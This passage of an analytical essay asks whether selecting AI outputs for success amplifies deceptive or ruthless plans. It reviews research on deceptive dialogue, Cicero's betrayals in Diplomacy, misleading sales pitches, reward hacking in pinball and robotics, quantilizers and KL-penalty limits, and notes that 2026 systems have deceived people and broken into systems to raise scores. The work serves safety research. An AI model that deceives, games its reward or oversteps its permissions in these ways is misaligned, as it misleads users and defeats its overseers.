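Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, provided a way to count deception. They had language models talk to each other in four settings, including the bargaining game. In the other three, a seller tried to get a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist advised a patient, and a charity worker asked for a donation. No people took part, and the researchers reused nothing from the 2017 negotiators.

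Their measure, belief misalignment, looks at what the listener ends up believing:

belief misalignment = (errors in the listener's beliefs at the end − errors at the start) / number of messages from the speaker

If a buyer is wrong about one of a house's five features at the start and about three after the seller has sent four messages, the misalignment is (3 − 1)/4, or 0.5. A language model estimates the listener's beliefs, and the published values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so they are useful for comparing models but do not give the share of messages that are lies. The measure can detect deceit by omission. In one charity conversation, the worker said nothing false but avoided discussing the charity's thin record, and the donor ended up believing the charity had already helped a hundred children. Twenty people rated 60 of the conversations for deceptiveness, and their ratings correlated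 more strongly with this measure (0.79) than with the four alternatives.

The study tested two of its models, both versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, before and after instruction tuning, which turns a predictor of text into an assistant. Of the models in the study, the untuned versions are the closest to imitators of people. With no instruction to deceive, they scored as follows.

| Model | House viewing, untuned | House viewing, tuned | Bargaining, untuned | Bargaining, tuned |
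|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Abdulhai and colleagues write that tuned models often deceive more in strategic tasks, and cite both of these tasks as examples. Their figures support this for the house task but not for bargaining, where tuning halved the smaller model's score and left the larger one's unchanged. Instruction tuning rewards answers that human raters like, not success at selling houses. Abdulhai and colleagues also suggest that the untuned 70-billion-parameter model may have scored low on the house task because it could not play the seller well enough for deceit to help, which would be a temporary failure of premise 4.

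A prompt can also act as selection. In the bargaining game, telling the models to maximise their points "at all costs" markedly lowered belief misalignment, which went against the argument. Abdulhai and colleagues think a clear goal left less room for misleading talk, and report that the same kind of instruction could raise misalignment where the goal was vaguer.

One run comes close to the direct test. It trained the untuned 8-billion-parameter model for success in the house task alone, using a method that learns from examples marked good or bad. Belief misalignment went from 0.42 to 0.44, which is no change given the spread of the results. But the task score fell from 0.52 to 0.40. Because the training didn't raise success, the run can't show whether success comes with deceit, and it is evidence neither for nor against premise 2.

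Training against deceit worked much better. When the reward included a penalty for misleading the buyer, the best version reached a misalignment of 0.11, with the same task score of 0.40. Training on filtered conversations alone gave a misalignment of 0.25 with no loss of task score. This fits the comparison with animal breeding, although the judge that assigned the penalty had unusually good information, because it had access to the true features of the house.

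### Cicero, which won without lying more

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players, as the great powers of Europe before the First World War, compete for territory. They negotiate in private before each turn and then submit their moves at the same time, so any promise can be broken. Lying is part of the game, so if selecting winners from imitated behaviour makes deceit more common anywhere, it should do so in Diplomacy.

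*It Takes Two to Lie* (Peskov, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) measured how often people lie when they play *Diplomacy*. Senders marked each message as truthful or not, and receivers marked whether they believed it. The dataset contains 17,289 messages from 12 games, and senders marked about 5 per cent of them as lies, even though players expect deceit and often benefit from it. A player has to be believed most of the time to benefit from an occasional lie.

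*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, a Meta program that combined a planner with a language model trained on human games. Over 40 games against people in an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human players' average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who played more than one game.

The planner began with a model of what people would do in the current position and adjusted it towards moves with better expected results. In simplified form,

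probability of a move ∝ human probability × exp(value of the move / λ)

where λ sets how closely the program keeps to human play. This is selection for success in a soft form. Like the odds rule, it multiplies the odds of a move by a factor that depends on how much better the move does. If people would betray an ally in a given position 1 per cent of the time, and betrayal is worth 3λ more than the alternatives, the factor is about 20 and the chance of betrayal rises to about 17 per cent. Cicero was not a pure imitator, since it had learned the value of positions partly by playing against itself.

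Cicero first chose moves for itself and suitable moves for the player it was addressing, and the language model then wrote a message to fit them. It therefore told an ally about a joint attack because it was planning that attack. Selection acted mainly on the moves, but a filter also discarded messages that the planner predicted would hurt Cicero's position, such as a warning to the player it was about to attack. The filter favoured withholding such information, but it did not favour lying about it.

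In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 games to test how honest Cicero was. People took 69 of the 168 seats, and copies of Cicero took the rest. The people knew that some opponents were programs. They marked their own lies, and before each round of negotiation they entered their intended moves.

Cicero won 20 of the games. Copies of Cicero held 59 per cent of the seats, so they would have won about 14 games if everyone had played equally well. Cicero also held more territory on average than people did in each of the seven positions, so its advantage did not come only from having more seats.

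A program compared what players had promised in their messages with what they then did.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| Cicero to person | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.57% |

Cicero broke promises to people about half as often as people broke promises to one another. However, in a check of about 4,800 messages, only 51 per cent of the broken promises that the detector flagged were real, and it found 71 per cent of the real ones. The comparison holds if the detector made similar mistakes about people and about Cicero. The comparison also covers only promises about particular moves, so it misses a player who agrees to a long alliance in bad faith.

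People marked 318 of their own messages as lies, 273 of them to Cicero and 45 to other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues give these as 3.7 and 0.6 per cent of all the messages people sent. As shares of the messages sent to each kind of recipient, they are about 5.3 and 2.0 per cent. People may have lied to Cicero more often because they thought it would hold no grudge. They took 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages and 7.1 per cent of other people's messages for lies, but they spotted only five of the lies people told each other.

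Wongkamjan and colleagues also tested how much Cicero's messages mattered. In 180 games among copies of Cicero, some copies could send full messages, some only messages about moves, some only random messages from old games, and the rest none. The best form of communication added 0.2 territories, which was not distinguishable from zero, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Cicero won through its moves, and if its messages barely affected its results, the success ratio of lying may have been close to one, so even selecting among messages for success would have done little to favour lies.

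Some researchers dispute that Cicero was honest. The survey *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany on a plan to invade the North Sea. Cicero then promised England support if anyone invaded the North Sea, and told Germany once it had England's trust. Abdulhai and colleagues also cite Cicero as a case where planning towards a goal produced deceit that nobody intended. Meta's team, answering questions on Reddit as MetaAI_Official, said that Cicero sometimes changed its mind about its moves but "does not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead opponents".

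These positions disagree less about the facts than about what counts as deceit. A program can send a message that accurately states its planned move, then plan again later, find that betrayal now scores better and attack without warning. Every message was true when it was sent, but England still loses its fleet. A rule that messages must match current intentions doesn't prevent this, because the intentions can change. The second plan matters as much to the selection argument as the first message, because selection picked the betrayal.

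Diplomacy players accept betrayal when they sit down to play, so it is an ordinary plan in the game, like a bluff in poker. Cicero is a counterexample to the claim that selecting for success must raise the rate of lying. It kept selection for success separate from lying by selecting moves and deriving messages from them. Best-of-n on whole sales pitches or emails lacks this separation because it selects the words themselves.

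### Pitches, speeches and posts that won an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used two language models of about eight billion parameters, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles. They were instructed to stay faithful to the source and wrote two versions for each item. Twenty simulated readers, played by another language model, chose between the versions. El and Zou then trained each model on the versions that the majority preferred. This is a single round of refitting on winners, with n = 2.

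Another language model checked 1,024 outputs per task before and after training. In the sales task, it flagged pitches that would probably count as unfair or deceptive under American consumer law. In the other two tasks, "disinformation" meant any number or quantitative claim that was not in the source, such as 80 deaths in a bombing when the article reported at least 78.

Choosing the better of two outputs allows a check that El and Zou do not make. Suppose a share p of outputs is flagged, the two outputs in a pair are independent, and a flagged output beats a clean one with probability w. The share of flagged outputs among the winners is then

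p² + 2p(1 − p)w

If training reproduces the winners exactly, we can calculate w from the shares before and after training. A w of 50 per cent means that readers were indifferent to the offence. In the table, the gain is the trained model's win rate against the model before training, in percentage points above 50 per cent.

| Task and model | Gain | Flagged before | Flagged after | Implied w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
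| Sales, Qwen | 0.08 | 0.91% | 1.43% | 79% |
| Sales, Llama | 6.26 | 2.28% | 2.41% | 53% |
| Elections, Qwen | 2.41 | 5.70% | 6.97% | 62% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.16 | 5.08% | 6.41% | 64% |
| Social media, Qwen | 5.44 | 1.66% | 3.97% | over 100% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.82 | 7.78% | 6.64% | 42% |

Flagged outputs became more common in five of the six cases and rarer in one. The increases are mostly modest, because picking one winner from each pair can at most double a share. The share in the fifth row more than doubled, but chance could explain the excess. The counts are small, about 17 posts before and 41 after, and three runs of the checking model on the same outputs gave shares from 3.2 to 5.0 per cent. Training may also have changed the model's general habits, beyond making it copy the winning posts.

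The sales figures are weak evidence that misrepresentation made pitches sell better. Qwen's misrepresentations rose by more than half, from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15, but its pitches sold no better than before. Llama's pitches sold noticeably better, by 6 points, but only an extra 0.13 per cent of them were misleading, which is too few to explain the gain. Most of Llama's improvement must have come from something other than the kind of misrepresentation that the checking model looked for.

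El and Zou's abstract obscures this by combining results from different runs. It reports a 6.3 per cent increase in sales alongside a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure comes from the training just described, which raised deceptive marketing by 5.7 per cent. The 14.0 per cent figure comes from another method, in which the model also learned to predict the readers' comments, and which raised sales by 5.9 points. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. The social media figures are the most striking, and they do come from the same run. Qwen gained 7.5 points with the second method, while the share of its posts with invented numbers rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent. With the same method, Llama gained 2.4 points and its share fell from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent.

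The results also depended on the audience. The first set of readers had short biographies, some borrowed from film characters. When El and Zou replaced these with bare demographic profiles, misrepresentation in sales still rose by 18 per cent on average across the models and methods, and populist language rose by 19 per cent. The rate of invented numbers in the election statements did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour became slightly rarer. El and Zou suggest that exaggerated marketing appeals to almost everyone, while the appeal of other tactics depends on the reader.

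Real people preferred the pitches of a trained Llama to those of the original in 520 of 925 comparisons, which confirmed that the training had worked. But they saw only the pitches, so they could not discover that a watch case described as silicone might be made of something else. A customer who received the case could have found out. El and Zou propose training on feedback from real users, who can check claims and punish invented ones.

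Both models had already been tuned to be helpful and honest assistants, so neither was a plain imitator at the start. The first column therefore shows how often the tuned models misled, not how often human advertisers do. The experiment shows that selecting for an audience's approval can undo a little of that tuning. An untuned model might start with a higher share of deceptive pitches, and readers might respond to them differently.

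### Adventure games with labelled misdeeds

*Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan, Chan and colleagues, 2023) introduced MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text adventure games in which the player chooses among written options. Labels mark choices that involve deception, harm to others or power-seeking. Agents trained to collect as many of the games' achievements as possible behaved worse by these labels than agents that chose at random. Pan and colleagues also found ways to steer agents towards better conduct, with some loss of reward.

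The comparison with random choice gives the benchmark a baseline from before training, which most of the other experiments lack. But random choices are not human play, and the trained agents had not imitated anybody. The language models that Pan and colleagues tested alongside them were already tuned as assistants. The games' writers also determined the success ratio, since they decided whether a player who steals the crown becomes king or goes to prison. They could make ruthlessness succeed as often as they liked.

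### Why the systems of 2026 are not a clean test

Developers have trained the leading systems of 2026 with a great deal of reinforcement learning on top of imitation, and some of these systems have deceived people or gone beyond what they were allowed to do. Several processes could produce this behaviour, so an incident does not by itself confirm the selection argument.

Suppose that, to raise its score on a test, such a system breaks into a computer it was told to leave alone. Reinforcement may have amplified a break-in plan learned from people, or found one by trial and error. Or training on thousands of honest tasks may have taught the system to persist, which led it to get past the barrier. The first explanation predicts that the model already proposed break-ins occasionally for that kind of task before reinforcement. Checking this requires sampling the model as it was then, which outsiders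 can seldom do.

Rewarding systems for success may increase the share of ruthless plans, but the same developers also train their systems not to deceive, which reduces it. So neither good nor bad behaviour in a system settles whether selecting for success makes ruthless plans common. The public record also contains only the incidents that came to light.

One experiment would avoid these problems with fairly little extra work. Measuring the base rate already requires readers to label several thousand plans from a model trained only to predict human text. If the readers labelled them without knowing the scores, researchers could then apply best-of-n, top-fraction selection and a pass/fail test to the same plans without further training. That single batch would give the base rate, the success ratio and the amplification factor. Adding several rounds of refitting would show whether the success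 ratio stays constant as the model changes.

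## The reply that ruthless plans are too rare to matter

Selection only changes how likely the imitator's existing plans are. As worked out earlier, best-of-n makes a plan at most n times likelier, and top-fraction selection makes it at most 1/q times likelier. Defenders of selection can therefore reply that a plan that is rare enough among people will still be rare after selection.

Suppose that one plan in a billion is an attempt to seize power. Best-of-100 can make such plans at most a hundred times as common, or one in 10 million. A firm that uses it a million times should expect at most 0.1 such plans, so it has at least a 90 per cent chance of never getting one. This calculation holds whatever the scoring rewards and, unlike filters, the other main defence, it doesn't require anyone or anything to recognise a power grab.

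### The quantilizer's guarantee

The formal version of this reply is Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which chooses at random from the top-scoring fraction q of human plans. Let D(x) be the probability that people would produce plan x, and Q(x) the probability that the quantilizer chooses it. Let C(x) be any harm the plan does that its score fails to reflect. This harm can be zero but not negative. Since Q(x) is never more than D(x)/q,

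sum of Q(x)C(x) ≤ (1/q) × sum of D(x)C(x)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the expected harm of human plans. Suppose one bid in 1,000 contains forged references and each forgery costs the city $200,000. Human bids then cost the city an average of $200 each. Choosing from the top tenth can raise this average to at most $2,000, which happens only if every forged bid ranks in the top tenth. This limit holds even if the firm doesn't know what C is or that forgery is the problem.

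According to MIRI, Taylor also showed that no other method does better on these terms. Suppose a rival method makes some plan 50 times as likely as it is among people. All the unmeasured harm might lie in that plan, and the method would then do 50 times the human harm. So a method that guarantees at most ten times the human harm, wherever the harm lies, can't make any plan more than ten times as likely. Within that limit, a method gets the highest average score by making the highest-scoring plans ten times as likely and dropping all the others, which is what a quantilizer with q = 1/10 does.

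MIRI uses the same reasoning to answer an old worry that agents content with "good enough" might reach it by building a machine that maximises. People seldom do this, so a quantilizer seldom will. However, in a trade where people routinely hand decisions to optimising software, such plans are already common, so the protection is weak.

The guarantee limits harm only relative to human conduct, so it helps little if human plans already do too much harm. It also assumes that a plan does the same harm whoever carries it out. One landlord who copies a rival's rent increase does little harm, but ten thousand landlords who get the same plan from the same system on the same day could raise rents across a city. The records of individual landlords would not have shown that harm.

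Carey examines what happens when the unmeasured harm can be negative, meaning that some plans do good that the score overlooks. A builder's habit of checking the scaffolding twice is an example, and selection may remove it because it takes time. If human plans have an average unmeasured loss of k, and no plan does more than c of unmeasured good, then the average loss after selection is at most

k/q + (1 − q)c/q

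With k = $200, c = $1,000 and q = 1/10, the limit is $11,000 instead of $2,000. If the unmeasured good has no upper limit, only plain imitation gives any guarantee, and the quantilizer gives none. Carey also considers the opposite case, where the unmeasured good is unlimited but the unmeasured loss is limited. The best guarantee then comes from either plain imitation or always taking the top-scoring plan, and a quantilizer between the two does worse.

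These complications concern the plans' overall value. The number of ruthless plans can't be negative, so a developer who wants few coups and does not offset them against good deeds elsewhere can still rely on the original guarantee.

### How strictly to select

A quantilizer is useful only if the high scorers include plenty of good plans. Suppose one bid in 1,000 is ruthless and the ruthless bids score highest. The next 20 per cent are honest bids good enough to win, and the rest lose.

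| Fraction kept | Ruthless | Honest and good enough | Losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.1% | 20% | 79.9% |
| Top 50% | 0.2% | 40% | 59.8% |
| Top 20% | 0.5% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Top 1% | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| Top 0.1% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Keeping the top fifth of plans gets nearly all the benefit. Keeping more lets in losing bids, and keeping fewer replaces honest winning bids with ruthless ones. The developer has to find a good fraction without knowing where the ruthless plans rank. If honest bids cannot win, perhaps because the official takes bribes, no fraction works and the developer needs a different measure of success.

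One alternative is to keep every plan that scores within, say, 5 per cent of the best. This lets in fewer mediocre plans, but it doesn't limit how much more common a rare plan can become. If a single ruthless plan scores far above the others, it will be the only one left.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which a program could raise its score in a way nobody wanted. In video pinball, it could trap the ball between two bumpers, where the ball bounces indefinitely and earns points. A hopping robot earned its score by leaning forward, although the aim was to travel without falling over. A car earned its score by being far to the right, although it was supposed to reach a finish line. In all three tasks, programs trained by reinforcement learning to maximise the score got high scores but did badly at the real task.

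The quantilizers beat those programs every time but did not reliably beat plain imitation. Learning from the top hundredth of the demonstrations helped the hopping robot substantially. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task that met the conditions of Taylor's guarantee. A shortage of examples may be part of the reason, since the top hundredth of the 380 recorded pinball games is only about four.

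In a discussion in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, one participant called training a quantilizer an open problem. Training may be unnecessary if the developer can draw many plans for each one it uses. Suppose the developer draws 100 plans from the imitator, ranks them and picks one of the best ten at random. On average 100p of the plans are ruthless, and each has at most a one-in-ten chance of being picked, so the chance of picking a ruthless plan is at most 10p. An exact quantilizer with q = 1/10 has the same cap, and here the developer never has to write down the distribution.

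### Many uses

A low rate per use can still produce many events. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of prompts, while deployed models process billions a day. If one use in 10 million produces a ruthless plan, a billion uses a day produce a hundred such plans.

The chance of at least one bad output in N uses is

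1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N)

where each p is the chance for one particular prompt. These chances can differ enormously. An average of one in a billion might mean that one prompt in a million produces a ruthless plan one time in 1,000, and that the others never do. On that one prompt, best-of-100 could return a ruthless plan 9.5 per cent of the time. The average over all prompts still obeys the cap, but this is no help to anyone affected by that plan. On the other hand, the dangerous prompts probably have something in common, and a developer who works out what it is can turn off selection for them.

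The reply also depends on knowing that p is as low as one in a billion. To be 95 per cent confident of this, a tester would have to read about three billion plans without finding a ruthless one. Jones and colleagues developed a method that requires less testing. They estimate the probability of a bad output for each test prompt, however small, and take the ten prompts with the highest probabilities. These highest probabilities grow regularly as the number of prompts increases, so they can extend the trend to a much larger set.

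They tried this with prompts that asked for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. From 900 prompts, they forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86 per cent of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across their tests with such prompts, about a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error. They also applied the method to power-seeking actions. Their longest forecasts covered a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested, but forecasting a billion uses from a thousand test prompts would mean covering a million times as many. The method can show that p is too high, but it cannot yet confirm that p is as low as one in a billion.

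### Selection at every step

The risks from separate uses add up, but within one task, the factors by which successive selections can raise a ruthless plan's probability multiply. Ten steps of best-of-10, like ten choices from the top tenth, can raise it by a factor of up to 10 billion, so the cap gives no protection. Gentler selection only means that this takes more steps. Thirty steps of best-of-2 allow a factor of just over a billion, and a software agent may take hundreds of steps.

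Plain imitation need not deteriorate in this way. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) consider tasks that nobody can restart, such as a sales representative's emails to a possible client. Their imitator keeps several models of the person it copies and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one model assigns a 2 per cent chance to forging a reference and another assigns zero, the imitator will not forge one by itself. The resulting probabilities add up to less than one, and the imitator asks the person to choose with the remaining probability. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that an event that is unlikely with the person in charge also has a limited probability under the imitator, even over an endless series of actions. The requests for help become rare.

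A simulated travel agency illustrates this. Its three fussy clients leave if their restaurant recommendations don't suit them. Over roughly 33,000 time steps, the imitator asked for help about 490 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs. The proof doesn't carry over to an agent that also selects for success at each step, because selection is designed to make some actions more likely than they would be for the person being imitated.

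The damage that step-by-step selection can do depends on why a scheme is rare. If a tenth of people would take each step, an agent that takes every step from the top tenth of options can be certain to carry out the scheme. But suppose a scheme begins with a decision that one person in a million would make, followed by three steps, each of which one in ten would take. People carry it out once in a billion tries. The agent carries it out at most once in 100,000 tries, because selection can make the opening decision only ten times as likely.

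Compounding is therefore most dangerous when a scheme consists of common steps, such as keeping quiet about a fact, flattering an official or finding a friend a useful post. A scheme that requires a murder is much harder to reach, although an agent that can choose murder at every step has many chances to do so.

The ruthless option doesn't have to rank first for selection to make ruthless schemes much more common. Suppose a scheme has nine ruthless steps, each of which one person in ten would take, and the ruthless option at each step is five times as likely as the others to pass a test. Selecting only options that pass raises the ruthless share at each step from 10 to 36 per cent, and the chance of the whole scheme from one in a billion to about one in 11,000.

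The defender's best answer is to limit total selection over the whole task. Suppose the developer allows selection by a total factor of 100. An agent could draw a hundred complete plans and choose one. If it has to choose step by step over ten steps, it could use best-of-10 at two steps and plain imitation at the other eight, or keep the top 63 per cent of options at every step. Over a hundred steps, it would have to keep the top 95 per cent each time, so it could barely select at any step.

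Such a limit makes the system less capable. Choosing the best of 10 draws at each of ten steps takes only 100 short draws, and it may find a sequence of steps that the imitator would otherwise produce once in 10 billion complete plans. A developer competing with less careful rivals will be tempted to select at each step. Drawing complete plans in advance is also difficult when each step depends on how a client or an opponent responds to the previous one.

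### The break-even rule

A low rate may still be too high if the rare plans do most of the harm. The expected harm of a system is

base rate × amplification factor × number of uses × harm per ruthless plan

or p × A × N × H. The system breaks even when this equals the total benefit of its uses. If the average use brings a benefit of g, the number of uses appears on both sides and cancels out, leaving

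p × A × H = g

The right value for H depends on how A was obtained. If A is the cap, H is the average harm of ruthless plans before selection, because the quantilizer's guarantee already covers the case where selection favours the most destructive ones. If A is a measured amplification factor, the developer must also measure the harm of the selected plans, which may do more damage than the average ruthless plan because selection has kept the ones most likely to work.

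Suppose that one sales pitch in a hundred contains a serious lie, that each such lie costs a customer $50, and that the average pitch brings $3 of benefit. Plain imitation then does 50 cents of harm per pitch, so the system breaks even at an amplification factor of 6. In the worst case, best-of-10 has a factor of 9.6, and the harm exceeds the benefit. A pass/fail test in which lying doubles the chance of success has a factor of just under 2, so it does about a dollar of harm per pitch. That is less than the $3 benefit, but a million pitches would still contain almost 20,000 lies. The result depends on each lie doing limited damage that a refund could repair, not on lies being rare. The calculation also offsets the customers' losses with the seller's gains, which the customers might not accept.

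For a seizure of power, suppose that p is one in a billion and that best-of-100 multiplies it by 100, the most it can. Suppose also that a successful seizure does $1 trillion of damage, and that one in 10,000 of the plans would succeed if the system issued it. H is then $100 million and the expected harm is $10 per use, so the system breaks even if the average use is worth $10. If one plan in a hundred would succeed instead, p could be at most one in 100 billion for the system to break even. A small error in the estimate of either probability can therefore change whether the system is worth using.

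The number of uses cancels out only for people who accept that enough small benefits can outweigh a catastrophe. Others will want to limit the total chance of one. If the limit is one in 10,000 over a billion uses, the chance per use must be no more than one in 10 trillion. If best-of-100 raises the chance a hundredfold, the most it can, p must be below one in a quadrillion, which no practical test could confirm by sampling.

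A low average rate of ruthless plans also hides a higher rate among the few people in a position to seize power. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests that aversion to risking resources is plausibly a large part of why people rarely try to take over the world. That aversion does less to restrain a general who is about to be dismissed. Historically, there have been about four coup attempts per hundred country-years. Suppose each country has a hundred potential coup leaders, and each of them asks an imitator for a hundred plans a year and follows them. If the imitator matches the historical rate, one plan in 250,000 is a coup. Using best-of-100 selection for each plan could raise this to one in 2,500, or four attempts per country per year.

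That worst case requires coup plans to outrank everything else the generals might do. Many of their requests will be for things like a training schedule, where a coup would not help. If plans faced a pass/fail test and coup plans were only twice as likely as ordinary ones to pass, there would be about eight coup attempts per hundred country-years, still twice the historical rate.

Developers can also use selection less often when the stakes are high. If one use in 1,000 could lead to disaster, they could use plain imitation for those uses and best-of-100 for the rest. This would cut the worst-case risk from those uses by a factor of 100 and give up the benefits of selection in only 0.1 per cent of cases. Developers would have to identify the dangerous uses from the request alone, which is easier for a general's question about troop movements than for an innocent-looking question about payroll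 software.

### Which plans stay rare enough

The reply works for a plan that people rarely choose even when someone asks for help, provided that the system selects complete plans a limited number of times and the damage has a known limit. Blackmailing an official to win a contract for repainting a school probably qualifies. The reply does not work for everyday lies, which are common before any selection, so a firm that tolerates them must do so because they do little harm.

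The reply is also weak when a plan gains power gradually through steps that resemble ordinary office politics, unless the developer limits selection over the whole task. For an outright coup, the reply works for the plans of the millions of people who have no troops, but much less well for those of the few who do. Even for people without troops, p has to be the probability that the imitator gives the plan, which can be higher than the probability that people give it.

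## When the imitator allows what people would never do

Selection uses the probabilities that the imitator assigns to plans, so how often people choose a plan affects the result only through the imitator's estimate of that rate. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty ideally reweights the imitator's probabilities by reward, much as Cicero's planner reweighted moves.

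Suppose that one bidder in a billion would blackmail an official to win a contract, but the imitator proposes blackmail one time in 10,000. A developer who worked from the human rate would expect best-of-100 to return blackmail for at most one contract in 10 million. The true limit is almost 1 per cent, because the caps on selection limit how much it can multiply the imitator's rate, not the human rate.

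An imitator can also allow too little, for example by being too weak to produce a competent fraud. But there is a systematic reason for a good imitator to allow too much in situations its demonstrators never faced.

### Why a careful predictor allows too much

Suppose a clerk has made 10,000 honest payments, and a colleague had to countersign each one. The company then stops requiring countersignatures, and the imitator has to predict what the clerk will do. She may always be honest, or she may be honest only while somebody checks. Her record fits both explanations equally well, so if the imitator initially gave the second a thousandth of the first's probability, it still does. It therefore gives theft a chance of about one in 1,000, even if this clerk would never steal. Another million honest, countersigned payments would not change that figure.

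The usual way of training imitators also favours allowing too much over allowing too little. The lower the probability an imitator gave to what the person actually did, the larger its penalty. If it gives a 1 per cent chance to something that nobody does, its average penalty rises by only about 0.01 nats, but if it gives no chance to something that people do once in a million times, its average penalty becomes infinite.

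A plain imitator would steal about once in every thousand occasions of this kind, a small error that fits Cohen and Hutter's view that pure imitation is probably safe. But if theft scores highest, best-of-100 will return it 9.5 per cent of the time. Choosing only honest demonstrators doesn't remove this risk, because their records don't cover circumstances they never met. So something very like Premise 1 can be true of the imitator even if Premise 1 is false of the demonstrators.

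### Close to the imitator, far from the person

Developers hope that a KL penalty, by keeping a system near its imitator, also keeps it near the people imitated. Cohen and colleagues show with a two-outcome example that this doesn't follow. Write KL(A‖B) for the average of ln(A/B) over the outputs of A. Suppose the person never forges a reference, while the imitator and the new system both forge one 1 per cent of the time. Then

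KL(person‖imitator) = ln(1/0.99) ≈ 0.01

KL(system‖imitator) = 0

KL(system‖person) = infinite

The last value is infinite because the system sometimes does something to which the person assigns zero probability. With ordinary distances, two houses that are each within a mile of a well are at most two miles apart. KL divergence has no such limit, so the person and the system can both be extremely close to the imitator and still be infinitely far apart.

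The system in this example forges only occasionally, but one that always forges is only ln 100, or 4.6 nats, from the same imitator. A developer who allowed 5 nats would therefore permit constant forgery, even though the limit was meant to keep the system close to a person who never forges.

Replacing KL divergence with another measure can make things worse. Cohen and colleagues consider total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two systems give to the same set of outcomes. If the limit is one percentage point, a system can raise the probability of the highest-scoring plan by one point, even if a perfect imitator gives that plan zero probability. They prove that, under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the expected score. A finite KL limit at least rules out any action to which the imitator gives exactly zero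 probability.

### The theorem about unfamiliar situations

The clerk's imitator compared only two explanations. Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that compares every computer program that could have produced the data. This method, Solomonoff induction, gives a program L bits long an initial weight of 2^−L, so shorter programs start with more weight. Programs then gain or lose weight according to how well they predict. No computer can carry out the method exactly.

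Let U be the score that a system tries to raise, and let E be an event that has just happened for the first time. Choose any target below the highest expected score that the system could reach. Cohen and colleagues prove that some way of acting, π, beats the target and satisfies

KL(π‖imitator) < (d + K(U) + K(E) + K(target)) × ln 2

Each K is the length in bits of the shortest program for one part of the job. These programs compute the score, recognise the event and supply a number that encodes the target. The constant d covers the code that searches for good actions. (The published statement divides by ln 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser bound that also holds.)

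Once something new and easy to describe has happened, a system can pursue its score almost as well as possible while staying within a fixed divergence of the imitator. The bound does not depend on how decent the demonstrators were.

The proof extends the reasoning about the clerk. Any program that might describe the demonstrators can be altered to behave as before until E happens and then search for actions that beat the target. This adds at most Δ bits, where Δ is the number of bits in the brackets above, so the altered program starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original. The two programs make identical predictions until E happens, so no amount of data from before E can change that ratio.

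Every program has an altered twin, so when E happens the twins together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives any course of action at least 2^−Δ times the probability that π gives it. The logarithm of the ratio of π's probability to the imitator's is at most Δ × ln 2, and so is its average, the KL divergence.

Cohen and colleagues call d small but don't give a value. If Δ were 1,000 bits, the limit would be 693 nats. Best-of-n could reach that limit only if n had about 300 digits, so the theorem gives little reason for concern about a developer who picks the best of a hundred plans.

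In reinforcement learning over a long working life, by contrast, an allowance of 0.01 nats per word adds up to 693 nats after about 69,000 words, roughly the length of a novel. The system can imitate people perfectly until E happens, without using any of the allowance, and then use all of it to switch. The bound doesn't grow with the time the system spends pursuing its score afterwards.

More training data barely helps, because the amount of data doesn't appear in the bound. It can help only because more of the simple events will already have occurred, so the next unprecedented event takes longer to describe. But some new events are still simple to describe even after a lot of data. The clerk's trillionth payment can't have occurred among her first million, yet "payment number one trillion" is a very short description. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still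 to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the amount of data and the logarithm of that logarithm. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem is about scores, so it warns of unacceptable actions only if near-maximal scores require them. Cohen and colleagues consider this plausible when a system can keep its reward permanently at the maximum only by taking control of the process that sets it. The theorem also assumes an idealised predictor, whereas a real network doesn't consider every program and may never represent the idea that a clerk starts stealing when a rule changes. Cohen and colleagues answer that Solomonoff induction formalises extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so a failure there should worry anyone trying to make imitators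 more careful and open-minded.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

To test whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained to predict text, played the student. After each of the student's replies, a second model rated how positive the reply sounded on a scale from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). The unmodified Mixtral also served as the imitator, and the agent's behavior could not differ too much from the imitator's.

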